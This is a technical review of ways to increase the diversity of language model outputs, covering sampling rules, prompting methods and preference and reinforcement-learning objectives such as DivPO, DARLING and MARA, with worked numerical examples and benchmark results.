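Min-p seems to tolerate high temperatures better than top-p. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a temperature of 3, Llama 3 8B solved 28.8% of GSM8K problems with min-p and 2.5% with top-p. At a temperature of 1, it solved 75.4% with min-p and 76.3% with top-p. Min-p therefore helps most at temperatures where the model performs badly anyway, so the case for using it depends on evidence that those temperatures produce better ideas.

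### Top-H and Min-k

Min-p looks only at the top token's probability, which may be the same whether the model has a few strong alternatives or hundreds of weak ones. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, use entropy instead, which measures how spread out a whole distribution is. Top-H adds tokens in order of probability for as long as

H(q) ≤ α × H(p),

where H is entropy, p is the full distribution, q is the rescaled distribution over the tokens kept so far, and α is 0.4.

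On the confident distribution above, Top-H keeps one token. For ten equally likely tokens, H(p) is log 10, or 2.30, so the entropy limit is 0.92. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have 1.10, so Top-H keeps two of the ten. This helps keep text coherent, but it discards eight tokens that are as likely as the two it keeps.

At a temperature of 2, Llama 3.1 8B solved 39.4% of GSM8K math problems with Top-H, 13.7% with min-p and 2.7% with top-p. The abstract of *Top-H Decoding* describes the 25.63-point gap between Top-H and min-p as a gain on creative writing, but on AlpacaEval the same model gained at most 17.11 points. With Top-H at a temperature of 1, the model solved 76.4% of GSM8K problems, so raising the temperature to 2 nearly halved its accuracy.

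GPT-4o, as the judge, gave Llama's Top-H stories the highest average marks, but the test used only three prompts and did not measure how much the stories differed from one another. The objection about unequal tuning also applies here, because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose Top-H's α from 17 values using AlpacaEval prompts but kept the min-p and top-p settings fixed.

Min-k looks for a sharp drop in the sorted logits. It calculates

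wᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁) / (i × (z₁ − z_last))

for each position i and cuts the list where w is largest. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top. A separate rule sets a minimum number of tokens for distributions with no clear drop. Temperature divides every logit by the same amount, which cancels out in the formula, so the position of the largest drop never changes.

With Min-k, Llama 3 8B solved 77.4% of GSM8K problems at a temperature of 1 and 74.8% at a temperature of 10, where top-k, top-p and min-p all scored zero. Part of the advantage over top-p and min-p may come from truncating before applying the temperature, which keeps the same tokens at every temperature. But top-k also keeps a fixed number of tokens, 20 in this test, and still scored zero, so the set must also be small.

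At a temperature of 10, the model chooses almost evenly among the tokens that remain, so such stable accuracy suggests that Min-k often leaves only one token, or several that lead to the same answer. This helps reliability but may allow little variety. In 200 comparisons of text continuations, people preferred Min-k 75 times and Top-nσ, another rule that temperature does not affect, 67 times, with 58 ties. The difference was not statistically significant.

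### Asking for a distribution

Changing the prompt can produce answers that a decoding rule would rarely reach. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five responses, each with its probability, and tells it to sample either from the full distribution or from the tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by assuming that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. That reply is a familiar joke when a user asks for one joke, but a distribution of jokes when the user asks for several with their probabilities. This distribution may resemble the one the model learned in pretraining.

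One test of verbalized sampling used requests for the name of a US state and compared the results with how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.12 with verbalized sampling, 0.44 with a plain list of all the states and 16.2 with 500 separate requests for one state. The separate requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities the model wrote down with verbalized sampling were therefore very different from how often it named each state when asked for just one. They may reflect what it knows about the states rather than how it would choose one.

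For creative writing, the team used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 outputs per prompt. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity, measured by mean embedding distance, as direct requests. In a separate test of poems, a 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity of 45.4%. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model's diversity was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or 23.8% and 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

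Some of the improvement comes simply from asking for several answers at once, which lets the model avoid those it has already written. People rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

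The plain list provided 93% of the improvement for jokes, but nearly all of the improvement for stories came from adding the probabilities. Asking for more responses at once increased diversity further but lowered quality.

### Checks of accuracy and safety

To check accuracy, Zhang and colleagues collected five answers to each of 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA. When they scored the first answer or the one with the highest stated probability, the average accuracy across models was 31.0% with direct requests and 32.9% with verbalized sampling. The chance that at least one of the five was correct rose from 43.0% to 44.8%.

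Under this design, mistakes in answers with low stated probabilities don't lower verbalized sampling's scores. The first score ignores those answers and the second counts them only when they help, but someone looking for novelty may choose one. A test on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, is more informative because it counted every answer. The share of answers that were correct fell from almost 100% with direct requests to 96% with verbalized sampling, while the share of possible correct answers that appeared rose from 10% to 67%. Asking for a plain list gave 96% and 64%, so most of the loss in accuracy and the gain in variety came from asking for a list.

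The safety test gave six models 353 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark. On average, the models failed to refuse about 1.8% of the requests when asked directly and 2.5% with verbalized sampling, a small difference compared with the variation between models. The test did not combine verbalized sampling with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

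### Adding randomness from outside

A model can also use random text as a source of variation. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba tell the model to write a random string and then use it to work out its answer. To simulate a coin toss, for example, the model could add up numbers that stand for the characters and choose heads if the total is even. Even a model with a strong preference for heads can then give fairly balanced results, because it has no simple way to favour strings with an even total. Misaki and Akiba found that the method performed nearly as well as a pseudorandom number generator at choosing options with given probabilities, and that it increased diversity on open-ended requests. The method would not help with greedy decoding, which would produce the same string each time.

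Luo and colleagues use a program to supply the randomness. Their method is meant for long searches where a user may want hundreds of different ideas, such as looking for a research topic. For each new sentence, the program adds a random common noun before the prompt and, after the text written so far, a random three-letter beginning of a word. A model asked for a history topic might write "Pasta and the silk road" when given "food" and "Pas", or "Tibetan sky burials" when given "sky" and "Tib".

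Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list five interesting battlefields, 1,000 times with each method. Ordinary decoding produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, while their method produced 1,307 from around the world. The baseline was weak because each request left out the model's earlier answers. In a separate test on 50 brainstorming topics, their method still produced more distinct ideas than stronger alternatives, including showing the model its earlier answers and raising the temperature to 1.6.

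The new method's advantage is smaller when the user needs only a few answers. In a test on 100 prompts, its five answers were all different for 95% of prompts, compared with 85% for verbalized sampling, 82% for people and 15% for ordinary decoding.

This variety comes with weaker control over facts. A second step corrects grammar but not factual errors, because Luo and colleagues found that fact-checking by a language model tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. The relevance score for the battlefields was 0.98, compared with 1.00 for ordinary decoding. If this means that 2% of the 5,000 answers were irrelevant, and each of those was different, they would account for 100 of the 1,307 battlefields.

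### Changing the weights without training

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's weights without training it on examples. The method runs the model on creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and plain ones such as "Be precise", and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives. It then multiplies the weights that rank highly for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones by 1 + α, where α is a chosen strength. This requires access to the weights, so users of most commercial models cannot do it.

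The team tested six models from three families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to name ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common answers in all three families. Each model's ten most common words originally made up 25.5% of its output on average, and CreativityNeuro reduced that share by 10.2 percentage points.

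People also rated the models' suggestions for unusual uses of everyday objects. Originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but usefulness fell. One suggestion was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and attaching strips of wood. Raters found it original and surprising but less useful than the other suggestions they saw.

Schapiro and colleagues argue that the loss of usefulness reflects an existing trade-off, since the unchanged models' more original suggestions also tended to be less useful. They found that CreativityNeuro produced a 15.2% gain in the overall balance of originality, surprise and usefulness, but the gain was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the method may mostly exchange usefulness for originality. It also added little variety, making different suggestions from the same model only 2.4% less similar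 on average.

The change also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.13 percentage points. The team tried to prevent this by leaving out weights that were important for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. A different way of choosing the weights might scale up creative behaviour with less effect on factual performance.

### Is the variety hidden or lost?

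Zhang and colleagues conclude that models keep much of their diversity after post-training and that a suitable prompt can recover it. An opposing view is that the loss of diversity is in the weights, so nothing done at inference (when the model generates answers) can undo it. The Olmo 3 study gives this view some support, because making the model skip its reasoning hardly changed the diversity of its answers.

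A model's weights determine how likely each answer is for a given prompt, which is why repeating the prompt brings so little variety. Changing the prompt changes those probabilities. GPT-5.1 produced the names of more than a thousand battlefields without any change to its weights, so post-training had not removed that information, but the model was unlikely to produce the names when prompted in the ordinary way.

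The evidence is weaker for creative writing, which takes more than recalling names. In the poetry test, verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Some of the missing third may have been incoherent writing not worth recovering, but some may have been good poems that the model is now unlikely to write, whatever the prompt.

More capable models seem to have more variety to recover. In Zhang and colleagues' creative writing tests, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones. Luo and colleagues found that newer models repeated themselves more under ordinary decoding but produced more distinct ideas when given random nouns and word beginnings.

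## How can fine-tuning and preference data favour rare good answers?

Developers who can retrain a model can choose which answers it learns from. They often build DPO training pairs by sampling several answers from the model, scoring them with a reward model, and marking the highest-scoring answer as preferred over the lowest. An unusual answer that scores just below the best one is never the preferred answer, so training doesn't directly make the model more likely to repeat it.

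### Choosing the rarest good answer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but select the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, handles each training prompt in five steps:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model.
3. Set a parameter ρ, a percentage of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Answers within ρ of the top count as good, and answers within ρ of the bottom count as bad.
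4. Choose the rarest good answer and reject the commonest bad one.
5. Train the model on this pair with the DPO loss.

Suppose the pool for the brick question contains the five answers below, with invented rewards and probabilities. The rewards span 0.70, so with ρ at 10% an answer is good if it scores at least 0.83 and bad if it scores at most 0.27.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Ordinary DPO | DivPO |
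|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 0.90 | 40% | Chosen | |
| Paperweight | 0.88 | 25% | | |
| Red paint | 0.86 | 2% | | Chosen |
| "Bricks are useful" | 0.25 | 10% | | Rejected |
| Brick soup | 0.20 | 1% | Rejected | |

Ordinary DPO makes the usual answer, the doorstop, even more likely. DivPO instead promotes the red paint, whose reward is 0.04 lower. It also rejects a vague reply that the model gives often, rather than a worse one that it seldom gives. When ρ is 0, the two methods pick the same pair.

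The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, π equals π_ref and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value used for DivPO, doubling the probability of the red paint and halving that of the vague reply lowers the loss to 0.63.

The threshold is relative to the pool. If the scores of five poor answers ranged from 0.20 to 0.30, an answer that scored 0.29 would still count as good. A developer who needs to guarantee a standard of quality would have to add a fixed minimum score.

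Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to decide which answer is rarest. One uses the model's own probability for each answer. Another counts how often an answer's words appear in the other answers. The third asks a large language model to pick the most and least unusual answers.

### Personas and stories

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to generate a made-up person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. Any output in the correct format earned a reward of 1, so all valid outputs tied. DivPO therefore trained the model to prefer the rarest valid output over the most common one. The training data also included some pairs of valid and invalid outputs to preserve the correct format.

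Lanchantin and colleagues counted the different values for each attribute in 10,000 outputs per model and divided by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after online DPO, in which the model generates new training answers as it learns, and 54.1% after online DivPO with the word-count criterion. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points between the last two averages; the DivPO average is more than six times the DPO average.

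DivPO's outputs were in a valid format 99.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the original model. A reward model gave every model tested, including GPT-4o, an average score between 0.134 and 0.142, so the scores are little help in judging whether the new people were plausible. An invented city would count as a different value.

The task in the second experiment was to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Training used 5,000 titles, with 100 sampled answers for each, and testing used 1,000 titles. The results below use the probability criterion and 16 lists per test title.

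| Model | Different words in 16 lists | Average reward | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

In its headline result, at the 30% setting, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its win rate was 16 points lower. At 10%, it matched DPO's win rate but produced only 10% more distinct words. DivPO therefore lets developers choose a balance between quality and variety, but most of the added variety here came with a lower win rate.

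The criterion affected how many different words were produced at a given win rate. At win rates of about 68%, the probability criterion gave 54 different words and the word-frequency criterion gave 46. At about 84%, the two criteria gave almost the same number.

To make full stories, the team gave each model's word lists to the original Llama model. DivPO's lists led to more varied stories, but this tested whether DivPO supplied better prompts, not whether it had learned to write different stories. One printed story based on DivPO's words mentions the "Chimarera", apparently a garbled form of "chimera". Across the 16 stories for that title, the average reward fell only from 0.180 to 0.175, so the reward model may not penalise such errors much.

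A third experiment used 10,000 real chatbot requests. On AlpacaEval, DivPO at 40% produced 46% more distinct words than DPO, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 42.3%, compared with 41.3% for DPO. This one-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points reported for the unadjusted win rate. DivPO's answers were 12% longer, which leaves more room for distinct words.

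### Weighting pairs by how unusual they are

Developers can also keep every pair and give some of them more influence. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the deviation of the chosen answer, which is that answer's average distance from the other answers to the same prompt. The paper rescales these distances so that the smallest is 0 and the average is 1. For example, distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 could become weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The most typical answer then has no influence as a chosen answer, while the most unusual one counts five times as much as the middle one.

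The team applied the same weights to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the chosen answer and prefer it to the rejected one, without needing a reference model. The data were stories from a Reddit forum where many people respond to the same writing prompt, and the team used upvotes to measure quality. Upvotes also depend on how many people saw a story, so some good stories probably ended up as rejected answers.

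In a blind test, evaluators compared sets of four story summaries. They judged Diversified DPO's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and more often thought it contained the best story (68% to 24%). However, the evaluators were five of the paper's authors, and ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories had already produced more variety than GPT-4o. In the comparison with ordinary DPO, which isolates the effect of the weights, evaluators found Diversified DPO more diverse in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%. The difference in quality was not statistically significant.

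Chung and colleagues also found that Diversified DPO produced more varied stories than DivPO at similar quality when the data included enough stories per prompt. With at most four per prompt, Diversified DPO's quality fell, probably because too many chosen answers had a weight of zero. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced some of the added variety. DivPO had to select from the Reddit stories in this test, so the result may not hold when DivPO samples from the model being trained.

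Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four properties of the chosen answer:

weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality.

The developer sets each λ. Using diversity alone gives Diversified DPO. Surprise is how improbable the answer is under another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. Novelty is the absolute difference between how far apart in meaning an answer's words are and the same figure for the other answers to the prompt, so an unusually monotonous answer can score as highly as an unusually wide-ranging one.

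The training pairs came from more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, with each response rated by at least two people. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained this way produced more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o or the same models after ordinary fine-tuning or DPO, while quality stayed high. The automatic scores measured the same four properties that the training had weighted, so the human ratings and the results on NoveltyBench, a separate benchmark, are better evidence. Ismayilzada and colleagues report gains on both.

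### Controlling for length

Many diversity measures favour short texts, partly because longer texts repeat more words. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that this bias can enter the training data. When they used DivPO to select pairs of very short stories, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write shorter texts as well as more varied ones.

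Their method, Diverse-NS, asks a model for a five-sentence story containing three given words, and then asks it to redraft the story to be more diverse. The redraft becomes the chosen answer only if it meets four conditions:

- its reward is at least the median for first drafts;
- its reward is higher than the first draft's;
- it is more diverse than the first draft;
- its length is within five words of the first draft's.

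For each model, the team kept the 3,000 pairs of drafts with the largest gains in diversity out of 200,000. After this selection, the chosen stories were only 1.35 words shorter on average.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Diverse-NS raised the number of different cities across 100 invented people from 33 to 42, while DivPO lowered it to 31. Both methods used stories as training data, so DivPO's large gain on personas in the earlier experiment may depend on training for that task. Story diversity, measured by the average distance between words, rose from 0.852 to 0.858 with Diverse-NS and hardly changed with DivPO. The average reward fell from 0.145 to 0.141 with Diverse-NS but rose to 0.150 with DivPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, Diverse-NS slightly improved both reward and story diversity, but the number of different cities fell from 31 to 27.

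Training made the models' stories longer, even though the texts within each pair were equal in length. The measure of story diversity favours longer texts, so Deshpande and colleagues also ranked each story's diversity against other stories with the same number of words. Diverse-NS again produced the largest gain for Olmo 2 7B. The researchers did not ask people to judge the stories.

### Matching a target level of diversity

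All these methods assume that a model needs more variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead measure how far its variety is from that of a target population. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ².

The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. An R of 1 means the right amount of variety, a higher R means mode collapse, and a lower R means over-dispersion, or too much variety.

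Suppose people choose four survey answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Their collision probability, the chance that two people agree, is 0.30. A model that gives those answers 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the time has a collision probability of 0.535, so the ratio of its value to the human one is 1.78. A model that chooses evenly has a collision probability of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.83, so it is more varied than the people it should imitate. Because the ratio measures only the amount of variety, a model that reverses the human percentages to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% has a ratio of exactly 1, even though it gives every answer at the wrong rate.

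Supervised fine-tuning on the target population's answers can address both problems, because it reduces KL(p ‖ q), the divergence between the target p and the model q. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

A model that learns the target closely enough must therefore also have nearly the right collision probability. With limited data, the error can go either way. Averaged over repeated training runs,

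average C(q) − C(p) = variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ,

where bᵢ is the model's average error for answer i. The first two terms can't be negative, so they push towards collapse. The last is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers that are common in the target. For the model that chooses evenly every time, the variance is zero, the second term is 0.05 and the last is −0.10. The total of −0.05 is the gap between 0.25 and 0.30.

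The team fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of them had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B began close to 1, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back.

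For programming problems, the comparison used the structural similarity of Python programs instead of exact matches. Programs from the two Gemma models varied less than accepted human solutions, while those from the two Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level. The models' programs only had to parse as Python, not be correct, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

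Fine-tuning can also teach a model to reproduce a narrow range of answers, as it probably did when Olmo 3 learned from only two teacher models. Even a model calibrated to human answers gives a rare good answer only about as often as people do, which suits a simulated survey better than a search for new ideas.

### Limits of the pool and the measure

DivPO can only promote an answer that appears in its pool of sampled answers. If the model gives an idea once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 100 answers has about a 1% chance of containing it. Diverse-NS widens the pool with redrafts, but these still come from a model whose answers have already become less varied. Training on human-written answers avoids this limit but requires many good responses to each prompt.

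Other training methods are meant to widen what the model can produce. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) begins with further pretraining on varied creative writing, which weakens the model's ability to follow instructions. The method then restores this ability using the difference between the weights of the instruction-tuned and base models, with a setting for how much to restore.

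*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a post-trained model to insert passages that resemble a base model's writing, each opened by a special marker. People rated the results more creative than the ordinary post-trained models' writing in 70.3% of cases. The added variety also helped with later reinforcement learning on mathematics. After training with GRPO, this model scored about 5 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than the ordinary model did after the same training.

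The diversity measure sets a further limit, since training increases whatever the measure rewards. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined stories from a model trained to preserve diversity and found that their emotional arcs and types of opening had still lost variety. A model can therefore vary its words and subjects while still telling stories that start and develop in the same way.

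Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, 2026) criticise earlier methods for focusing on differences in wording, and instead train for both quality and variety of meaning. DivPO needs a loss based on pairs, so it can't simply adopt a reinforcement learning objective such as GRPO's. This restriction matters more now that some online reinforcement learning methods have outperformed DivPO in later comparisons.

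## How do novelty rewards work in reinforcement learning?

DivPO trains on pairs of answers to each prompt, one to favour and one to avoid. GRPO instead computes an advantage for every answer in a group, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation, so developers can include novelty directly in the reward. They then have to decide how to combine it with quality.

### Sum, product or gate

Let q be an answer's quality and d its difference from the other answers, both between 0 and 1. Three simple rewards are:

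- the sum, q + d;
- the product, q × d;
- quality plus gated difference, which is q + d if q is at least 0.5 and just q otherwise.

Suppose a group contains three uses for a brick. A is the doorstop, which is good but ordinary. B is the red paint, which is slightly less good but more unusual. C is nonsense. The table gives each use's reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Answer | q | d | Sum | Product | Gated |
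|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 (−0.89) | 0.090 (−0.72) | 1.00 (+0.39) |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 (+1.40) | 0.400 (+1.41) | 1.30 (+0.98) |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 (−0.51) | 0.095 (−0.69) | 0.10 (−1.37) |

All three rewards rank B first. The sum and the product both rank the nonsense answer above the doorstop answer, so training would discourage a good answer more strongly than a useless one. The gate ranks the nonsense answer last and gives the doorstop answer a positive advantage.

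The product gives a wrong answer no reward only if its quality score q is exactly 0. An automatic checker can score every wrong answer this way, but reward models seldom do. One remedy is to pass q through a steep S-shaped curve before multiplying. With 1/(1 + exp(−(q − 0.5)/0.05)), the three products become 0.10, 0.50 and 0.0003. Quality above the threshold (0.5 here) then adds almost no reward, so the threshold has to be high enough to exclude mediocre answers.

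### Grouping answers by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each answer's quality reward by a diversity score, d. Their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), samples eight answers per prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which of them say the same thing. An answer's d is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four programming jokes make the same pun on "bug" and the other two are each unique, the first two get 2/3 each and the others get 1.

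The classifier learned from human judgements of 1,000 pairs of answers and agreed with people on 78% of 100 new pairs. Multiplying quality by novelty also causes a problem when a reward model gives negative scores, because a bad answer that is different is then penalised more than one that repeats another bad answer.

The team trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot requests. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

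| Model | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING kept the smaller model's variety roughly where it started and increased the larger model's, while improving quality more than ordinary GRPO did. Li and colleagues also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the division turns small errors into large advantages when a reward model gives similar answers nearly equal scores. This change alone raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the diversity reward added only the remaining 2.6 points. The gain in variety needed both changes, as the number of distinct answers was 2.28 with only the division removed, 3.35 with only the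 diversity reward, and 5.49 with both.

NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same collection of human judgements as DARLING's, so a model that exploited one classifier's mistakes might also score well on the other. Adding quality and diversity, after putting them on the same scale, gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, nearly as good as multiplying them. The nonsense answer in the example above shows how either rule can fail, but how often that happens depends on the answers the model produces.

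On competition mathematics, the reward for a wrong answer was 0, so the product was also 0, however novel the answer was. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DARLING had an average pass@1 of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. For these problems, a language model labeled the classifier's training data by judging whether two solutions used different strategies.

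### Rewarding the whole group with a determinant

When a reward is based on average distance, a model can score highly by alternating between two ideas. Suppose it gives two unrelated answers twice each. Of the six pairs, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.67, the same as for four different answers with a distance of 0.67 between every pair. If the embeddings of the two repeated answers point in opposite directions, the mean rises to 1.33, which is higher than the 1.00 for four unrelated answers.

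Chen and colleagues close this loophole with Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which scores a group of k answers as

Σ rᵢ + α log det(K),

where K is the matrix of similarities between answers, as in the Vendi score, and α is the weight on diversity. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the answers' embeddings span. One exact copy flattens the shape, so the determinant is 0 for the two pairs of copies and 0.59 for the four different answers.

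The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which would wreck training, so the method adds the identity matrix I to K. It then credits each answer with what it contributes to the group:

log [det(K + I) / det(K₋ᵢ + I)],

where K₋ᵢ leaves out answer i. Each copy in the first group earns 0.41, and each answer in the second earns 0.63.

Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit, 100 times each. After GRPO, the model named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With average pairwise distance as the diversity reward, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers, which is consistent with the loophole. With the determinant as the reward, the model named 11 cities, but Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans still made up 86 of the answers.

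On GSM8K, DQO raised a small model's pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 fell slightly, from 76.8% to 76.3%. On general instructions, it raised another small model's average reward from 5.65 to 5.92. But DQO adds quality and diversity, so poor answers can still score well if they are diverse enough. In a separate comparison on these instructions, average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44 when the team added only a tenth of the identity matrix, which strengthens the diversity term.

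### Novelty among correct answers only

When a program can check answers, a developer can give the novelty bonus only to correct ones. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics. The bonus is one minus the answer's similarity to the closest match among earlier answers to the same problem and the others in the current group, so a copy gets no bonus.

The bonus goes on after GRPO has calculated the advantages:

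final advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × novelty,

where γ is a chosen weight. Suppose all six answers to an easy problem are correct. Their rewards are equal, so ordinary GRPO gives them no advantage and learns nothing. If the developer added a small novelty bonus to the raw rewards, GRPO would divide it by its own small standard deviation and give the more ordinary correct answers large negative advantages. Adding the bonus afterwards keeps it small, and no correct answer loses by being ordinary.

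ExTra also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions, which it identifies by how little uncertainty the model had, on average, while writing them. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO scored 47.1% on pass@1 and 66.4% on pass@16. With ExTra, it scored 52.0% and 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone added about 4 points to each measure, while restarts alone raised pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Hu and colleagues found smaller gains on a second model, of 1.0 points on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16.

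Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measure novelty by surprise instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model carry out long calculations but try fewer hypotheses and abandon fewer failed approaches. To preserve those habits, they calculate

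s = average of −log π_ref(token) over the 100 most surprising tokens.

The average uses only 100 tokens because solutions run to about 25,000, most of them predictable, and averages over whole solutions barely differ. The reward for a correct solution then changes by

0.1 × (s − mean) / standard deviation,

with a limit of 0.2 in either direction. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct solutions to the same puzzle.

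The reference model is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, so the same solution gets the same surprise score throughout training. If the model in training supplied the probabilities instead, an unusual method would stop counting as unusual as soon as the model learned it. The drawback of a frozen model is that a method can keep its high score after it has become the trained model's usual approach. Comparing correct solutions with one another limits this, since the bonus disappears when all of them are equally surprising, but a solution that returned to the old method would still get a smaller reward.

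On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult problems, pass@32 was 29% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 36% with the bonus, while pass@1 hardly changed (2.8% and 3.2%). The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. A simple sign test gives about a 23% probability of a split at least this uneven occurring by chance, so this result is weak evidence on its own. On the training puzzles, accuracy on one type, Bridges, was 79.5% without the bonus and 46.0% with it, although two of the other three types improved. Maniparambil and colleagues tested only one base model.

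### Correcting the objective itself

The methods so far add a measure of difference to the reward. Another approach starts from the distribution that training aims for. Under KL-penalised training, two equally good answers keep the ratio of probabilities that they had in the reference model. MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards so that every good answer becomes equally likely. From the formula for the optimum, two answers a and b end up equally likely when

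r(a) + β log π_ref(a) = r(b) + β log π_ref(b).

MARA therefore picks a good answer that the reference model finds likely, called the anchor, and raises the reward of the less likely good answers to satisfy this equation:

new reward = r(anchor) + β log(π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(answer)).

In the earlier example with four uses for a brick, the reference probabilities were 60% for the doorstop, 30% for the paperweight, 6% for the red paint and 4% for the soup. With β at 0.1 and a quality gate that excludes only the soup, the doorstop is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8. The paperweight's reward becomes 0.87 and the red paint's 1.03. At the optimum, each of these three uses has a probability of about a third, and the soup has a probability of almost zero.

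GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But for long texts, giving every good answer equal probability favors ideas that can be phrased well in more ways. An idea with a thousand good phrasings would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with one.

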